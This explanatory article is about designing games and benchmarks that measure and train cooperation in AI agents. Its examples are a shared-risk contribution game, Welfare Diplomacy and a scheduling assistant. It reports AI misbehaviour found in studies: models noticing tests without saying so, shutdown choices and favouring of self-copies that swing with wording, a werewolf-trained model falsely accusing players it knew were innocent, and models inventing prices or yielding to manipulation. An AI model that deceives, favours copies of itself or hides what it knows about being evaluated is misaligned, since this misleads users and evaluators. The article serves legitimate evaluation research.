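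Many of the games are too simple. Cooperation is easy to recognise when there are only two moves, but few real decisions are so clear-cut. In a more complex game, an agent may fail to cooperate because it reasons poorly, as many models did in the fishing simulation GovSim. Even two simple games can give unrelated results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but that the models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining.

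Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the classic games, and the models are also sensitive to details that don't change the payoffs. Models that emptied a shared lake did well when the same problem was presented as one about household rubbish. The amount of history in the prompt can matter just as much. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma choices with a history length of 1, but in only 25.3% with a length of 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time at every length.

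Tilli's third concern is that researchers may mistake a lack of strategy for goodwill. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a ten-round game for six players, who start with 40 units each. Every round, a player gives nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. If the group has given at least 120 units by the end, all the players keep their remaining units. If it has given less, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

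If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p) units, which is 36 when p = 0.1 and 4 when p = 0.9. This average is below 20 only when p is above ½, so the group should contribute only then.

Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share at every risk level (p) above zero. Four also contributed at p = 0, when contributing had no benefit. Several could identify the better option when asked, but went on contributing the same amount. Neutral wording did not change the pattern. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own cash mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from giving little at low risk to giving its share at high risk. A test at p = 0.9 alone would not have shown whether a model was responding to the risk or contributing out of habit.

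Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, especially in a game that looks nothing like the work people give it.

### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli suggests studying separate properties of agents instead of judging cooperation from a whole scenario. Researchers would ask how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and how much of that property a given agent has. The list below came out of a 2025 workshop:

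| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | alignment with other parties or values; altruism; spite or a wish to be ahead of others; impartiality; how much it discounts future rewards |
| Modelling itself and others | theory of mind; judging who is trustworthy; self-awareness; assumptions about unknown agents |
| Communication and commitments | transparency; credibility; trustworthiness; persuasiveness; coerciveness; deception |
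| Norms | expecting reputation to matter; understanding norms; following norms; sanctioning people who break them; establishing institutions |
| Strategy | goal-directedness; consistency; rationality and decision theory; finding equilibria; looking for Pareto improvements; assessing coalitions; exploitability |

Tilli does not claim that all of these properties are desirable. A readiness to punish, for example, could protect a group or start a feud. The list lets researchers test one property in many different tasks, so the wording of any one task matters less. They can also make some of these tasks hard to recognise as tests.

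The approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties, and Tilli accepts that a mistake here could make earlier results obsolete. Isolating a property is also difficult. Tilli cites a GovSim prompt as an example of a property that affects outcomes, but the prompt both asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone overfished and told them the sustainable catch.

Simulations can still help check predictions. Researchers could measure how readily several models punish aggression, predict whether the models would resist an attacker in Welfare Diplomacy, and then run the game. If the prediction failed, they would know that their list was incomplete or their measurements were wrong.

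### Tracing cooperation to its causes

An agent may help another because it values the other's welfare or because it expects something in return. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) separates these explanations by changing conditions that should affect helping under only one of them.

In one simulation, each model pays 10 credits per round to keep running and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between two work packages, each with set earnings for it and for another model. In some runs, the prompt also includes a statement that future partners will see the model's choices. This makes a good reputation more valuable but gives the model no new information about its current partner. A model that is more generous in these runs is probably acting at least partly for its own benefit.

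GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous with credits when its choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner from the start and changed little, so concern for its reputation does not explain its generosity. But when the prompt described a training evaluation that rewarded each model for its credits, Fable began to value credits for copies of itself more than credits for other models.

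Small changes in wording also had large effects. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if a partner described as its "continuation" would receive 10,000 credits. It almost never did when the partner was called a "fork", although the rest of the description was identical. Perrault and Wilder treat this as evidence that the model cares more about partners that seem closer to itself, but the model may simply have reacted to the word. They warn that current models do not have very stable dispositions in this area.

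The researchers also counted how often models mentioned being in a test or simulation. GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of ordinary runs, and in only 46% of runs whose prompt openly described an evaluation. A model may therefore know it is in a test without mentioning it.

Propensity scales are a more general way to measure what agents tend to do. In the method of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a language model uses a written rubric to mark, for each question, the range of a propensity that would lead to the right answer. A tested model's right and wrong answers then show where that model falls on the scale.

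Adding these scales to measures of capability improved predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar benchmarks. Prediction accuracy rose by an average of 0.019, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The gain was small but appeared for 10 of 12 models. The propensities in this experiment included risk aversion and a tendency to answer without enough knowledge, but none concerned cooperation.

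Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism and Machiavellianism. Cooperativeness and competitiveness have separate scales because an agent can be high on both, like a good team player who badly wants to win. The battery contains 8,376 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4o. A second model, working from the rubrics, recovered the exact intended range for 62.1% of the cooperativeness questions and 30.5% of all questions.

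That checks whether the questions fit the rubrics, not whether the answers predict behaviour. Romero and colleagues did not use the battery to measure any AI system. Short multiple-choice questions are also at least as simple as the games that Tilli criticises, and just as easy to recognise as a test. Games remain useful for checking whether an agent acts as its answers suggest.

### What to look for in a game

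Before choosing a game, a team needs to state the game's purpose. It might use the same game to reward a model in training, to test a finished model, or to build defences such as lie detectors. The team can check the purpose by asking what would happen if its model began to betray allies more often. The game is a test if the team would delay the release, but it is training the model to betray if the extra betrayals would raise the model's reward. Designers of a published test should also consider what would happen if others trained models on it.

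**All players can gain.** If one player's gain is always another's loss, cooperation can only mean teaming up against another player. To check for shared gains, designers can work out what each player gets when nobody cooperates, then look for an outcome that everyone prefers. They also need to consider the effects on people outside the agreement, such as the customers of companies that fix prices.

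**Skilled play does not depend on misleading others.** If deception raises scores, agents trained for high scores will tend to learn it. To measure the pressure to deceive, a team can train two copies of a model with the same partners and reward, but penalise one for statements it knows to be false. The team then compares their game scores before any penalty is subtracted. In the book-and-hats game, Ana earned 8 points by feigning interest in the hats and would have earned 6 by being honest, a quarter less. The check should use the partners the agent will train with, since betrayal earns far fewer points against partners who punish it.

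A good environment leaves players with real disagreements, because agents whose interests always coincide get no practice in bargaining or in refusing an unfair offer. Designers can check that the game has at least two efficient outcomes that the players rank differently. In the book-and-hats game, Ana prefers the deal that gives her 8 points and Ben 4, while Ben prefers the one that gives him 8 and her 6. Researchers also need to check whether agents pursue their own side. Welfare Diplomacy contains disputes over territory, but its GPT-4 players usually gave in immediately.

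### What researchers have to add

The same game can be a good or bad test depending on how researchers run it. **Unfamiliar partners** are necessary because copies of one agent share its habits. In the shared-risk game, six copies that each give 2 units per round reach the target of 120 exactly. If a different model replaces one copy and gives nothing in the last round, the pool stops at 118. With p = 0.9, the other five players' average payoff then falls from 20 to 2. Huynh and colleagues found that groups of exact contributors often failed in this way, while groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach the target.

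A useful set of partners includes agents from other developers and simple programs that always cooperate, never cooperate, or copy what others do. When Huynh and colleagues used fixed programs as partners, no model consistently found the response with the highest payoff for itself. The set should also include an agent trained to exploit others, because GPT-4's peaceful play in Welfare Diplomacy looked much less impressive once an attacker joined.

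**Separate scores** prevent success in one area from hiding failure in another. Suppose one agent scores 90 for winning and 20 for honesty, while another scores 55 and 50. Averaging puts the less honest agent ahead, 55 to 52.5. Researchers can measure welfare from everyone's payoffs, honesty by comparing what an agent says with what it knows and plans, and exploitability from what an attacker gains. They can then set a minimum standard for each.

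**Tests outside the game** show whether a habit carries over. Researchers can give the model an honesty test before and after training, and compare the model with a copy trained on something else. Within the game, they can rename the moves, change the story or lengthen the history while keeping the payoffs the same. If the results change sharply, they are weak evidence of a general disposition. Repeating the tests after any later training is also useful, because that training may weaken a cooperative habit.

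### How seven games compare

The next table applies these criteria to games discussed earlier. Its three yes-or-no questions closely match the requirements that Mukobi and colleagues set for Welfare Diplomacy.

| Game | Can all players gain? | Can players do well without misleading others? | Do real disagreements remain? | What researchers should add | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Yes | Yes, since false hints are impossible | No | Partners with unfamiliar conventions | Training or testing communication |
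| Overcooked | Yes | Yes | No, unless the cooks have different goals | People as partners; records of who did what | Training or testing adaptation |
| Standard Diplomacy | No | Sometimes, depending on the partners | Yes | Partners who punish betrayal; comparison of promises with plans | Testing |
| Welfare Diplomacy | Yes | Mostly, though some late attacks pay | Yes, if agents pursue them | Attackers; a version with neutral wording | Testing, or training with attackers included |
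| Bargaining for own points | Yes, compared with no deal | Not with trusting partners | Yes | An honesty score; partners who walk away | Testing |
| Bargaining for joint points | Yes | Yes, if the score uses true values | No | Self-interested partners | Training agents to find shared gains |
| Hidden-role game | Only within a team | Not on the hidden side | Yes, but the teams cannot settle them | New opponents; an honesty test outside the game | Testing, or training lie detectors |

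Welfare Diplomacy comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but the best evidence about it comes from 2023 models. It also takes far longer to run than a bargaining game. The two bargaining rows describe games with the same items and moves, so a team that likes a game but not the behaviour it rewards may only need to change the scoring.

### Choosing games for a scheduling assistant

Suppose a team is training an assistant to arrange meetings with other people's agents. Its user, Dana, needs to meet Lee, and there are three times when both are free. Neither benefits if they don't meet.

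| Time | Value to Dana | Value to Lee | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 11:00 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 42 |
| 16:00 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

Each of three plausible rewards favours a different time. An assistant rewarded only for Dana's value will push for 9:00, and may learn to say that she has no other time free. Rewarding the sum favours 16:00, the worst time for the person the assistant works for. Rewarding the product favours 11:00.

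The team could also keep the reward based on Dana's value and penalise false statements. The simulation contains her calendar, so it can check the assistant's statements about it. If honesty leads to 11:00 and a lie to 9:00, the lie gains 3 points. The penalty then has to exceed 3 points if the check catches every lie, or 6 if it catches half. The assistant could still decline to reveal her other appointments.

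If its reward is the product, the assistant has no reason to make this false claim, because moving the meeting to 9:00 would lower its reward from 42 to 20. If the team thinks Dana should count for more, it can square her value before multiplying. The scores then become 200, 294 and 160, so 11:00 still wins. Raising her value to the fourth power would give 9:00 the highest score.

This reward doesn't prepare the assistant for dishonest partners. Lee's agent could falsely claim that 11:00 is taken. Of the remaining times, 16:00 has the higher product, so the assistant would agree to it. Lee would get 10 instead of 6, and Dana 4 instead of 7. The team therefore needs some training partners that bluff, to teach the assistant when to make a counter-offer or suggest another day. The team should also record how much Dana loses to such partners, to measure how exploitable the assistant is.

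The team could build on Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests assistants in a similar situation. Each scheduling task has at least three times when both people are free, and the other side opens by asking for a time that conflicts with the user's calendar. One score records how good the final time is for the user. Another compares the assistant's steps with those of a reasonable negotiator, because an assistant that accepts the first offer may get a good time by luck. The models booked almost every meeting, but usually not at the best time for the user.

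The benchmark is incomplete as a training environment because the other person's preferences are always the reverse of the user's. If Lee valued the three times at 4, 7 and 10, the two people's values would add up to 14 whichever time the assistant chose, so it could never increase their combined value. A training set should therefore mix tasks with opposed preferences and tasks like the one in the table. Microsoft Research also notes that its measures don't account for the relationship between the two people, although bargaining hard with a senior executive may hurt the user more than an inconvenient meeting would.

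An agent also has to learn when to stop negotiating, so the team has to decide how heavily to penalize a failed negotiation. Hua and colleagues trained a small model on a version of this calendar task, rewarding it only for satisfying its user's preferences. It got the best available time in 38% of games but arranged a meeting in only 74%. A comparison copy trained on price negotiations got the best time in 16% but arranged a meeting in 92%. Some of the meetings the first model missed may have mattered more than getting a convenient hour.

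For the final tests, the team could borrow the duties in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which treats an assistant as the law treats a human agent. The assistant must not accept terms worse than its user's limit, exceed its authority or reveal confidential facts. The benchmark also records false claims and whether the assistant keeps trying when an institution stonewalls. The paper points out that an agreement rate measures none of these duties.

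### When the criteria conflict

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a tension between loyalty to the user and helpfulness to the person on the other side. Dana might reasonably prefer an assistant that gets her 9:00, while people who often have to deal with the assistant would prefer one that suggests 11:00. No test can settle how much weight Lee's interests should get. The team has to decide that, tell users what it decided, and report results for both people so that any loss to either is visible.

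Honesty and fairness can also conflict with privacy. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five assistants separate private calendars and had them arrange a series of meetings, each with three participants. Making room for a meeting often required moving an existing appointment, and some appointments were more disruptive to move than others. An assistant that keeps secret how disruptive each move would be protects its user's privacy, but the other assistants then cannot tell whose appointment should move.

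When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little information but caused the most unnecessary disruption and shared the burden least evenly of the seven models. DeepSeek V4 Pro caused much less disruption but revealed over three times as much. But a model can do well on both measures. Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least and caused the least unnecessary disruption, while scheduling about as many meetings as GPT-5.4 Mini. Zou and colleagues could see these differences only because they reported privacy, cost and fairness separately.

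Removing every reward for deception can leave an agent unprepared for deception by others, and can hide whether the agent itself would lie. The same game with the same scoring will rarely work for both testing honesty and training it, because a good test has to make lying possible and sometimes tempting, while a good training game should ensure that the agent gains nothing by lying.

### Why a set of games may work better

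A team can avoid some of these conflicts by using several games, each covering something that another leaves out. The scheduling assistant could learn to share tasks in varied Overcooked kitchens, learn to find shared gains by bargaining for joint points, and then practise scheduling meetings with partners that sometimes bluff. The team could keep Welfare Diplomacy and bargaining for its own points as tests.

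There is some evidence that training on a sequence of games can also improve the main skill. Hua and colleagues trained one model on six negotiation games, starting with one about scheduling meetings. It eventually scored 0.742 on scheduling, compared with 0.540 for a copy trained on scheduling alone. Its scheduling score kept rising while it learned two games about dividing items, although it was no longer practising scheduling.

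Training on more games does not always give better results. Hua and colleagues got a final scheduling score of 0.541 when they trained on the games in random order and 0.641 when they placed scheduling last. The sequences also involved more training than scheduling alone and started from a model that had already been trained to imitate price negotiations. Each game rewarded the model's own side, so the result shows better bargaining for the user but not greater honesty or fairness. Price training also taught the model to invent market prices, so each added game needs its own check for unwanted habits and its own reported score.

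### Deceptive games for testing

A game that rewards deception can be a good test when the tested agent is the one being deceived. Microsoft Research also paired its assistants with agents that tried to manipulate them. In the scheduling tasks, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the manipulative requests with any regularity. When the other three models went along with the conversation, they got much worse times for their users. Developers need to find such weaknesses before people rely on an assistant.

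A hidden-role game can also measure a model's capability to deceive when its role calls for it. But a model that lies as a werewolf may be following the rules as any human player would, so its lies in the game are weak evidence of whether it would lie to a user. To measure a model's disposition to lie, researchers need a separate test in which lying would help but nobody has asked for it.

The same game is a poor source of reward for an assistant, because it reinforces every lie that helps the model win. The model trained by He and colleagues accused players it knew to be innocent more often as training went on. Rewarding a model only for playing on the majority side would better fit a policy of differential progress.

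A team training an assistant to detect deception also needs to choose its opponents carefully. If the deceivers learn during training, the team produces better deceivers as well as better detectors. If they stay fixed, the assistant may learn only their particular tricks. The team can reduce both problems by training against a varied group of fixed deceivers and holding others back for the final test. It should also keep some test scenarios private, because a model trained on the test can score well without becoming any harder to deceive.
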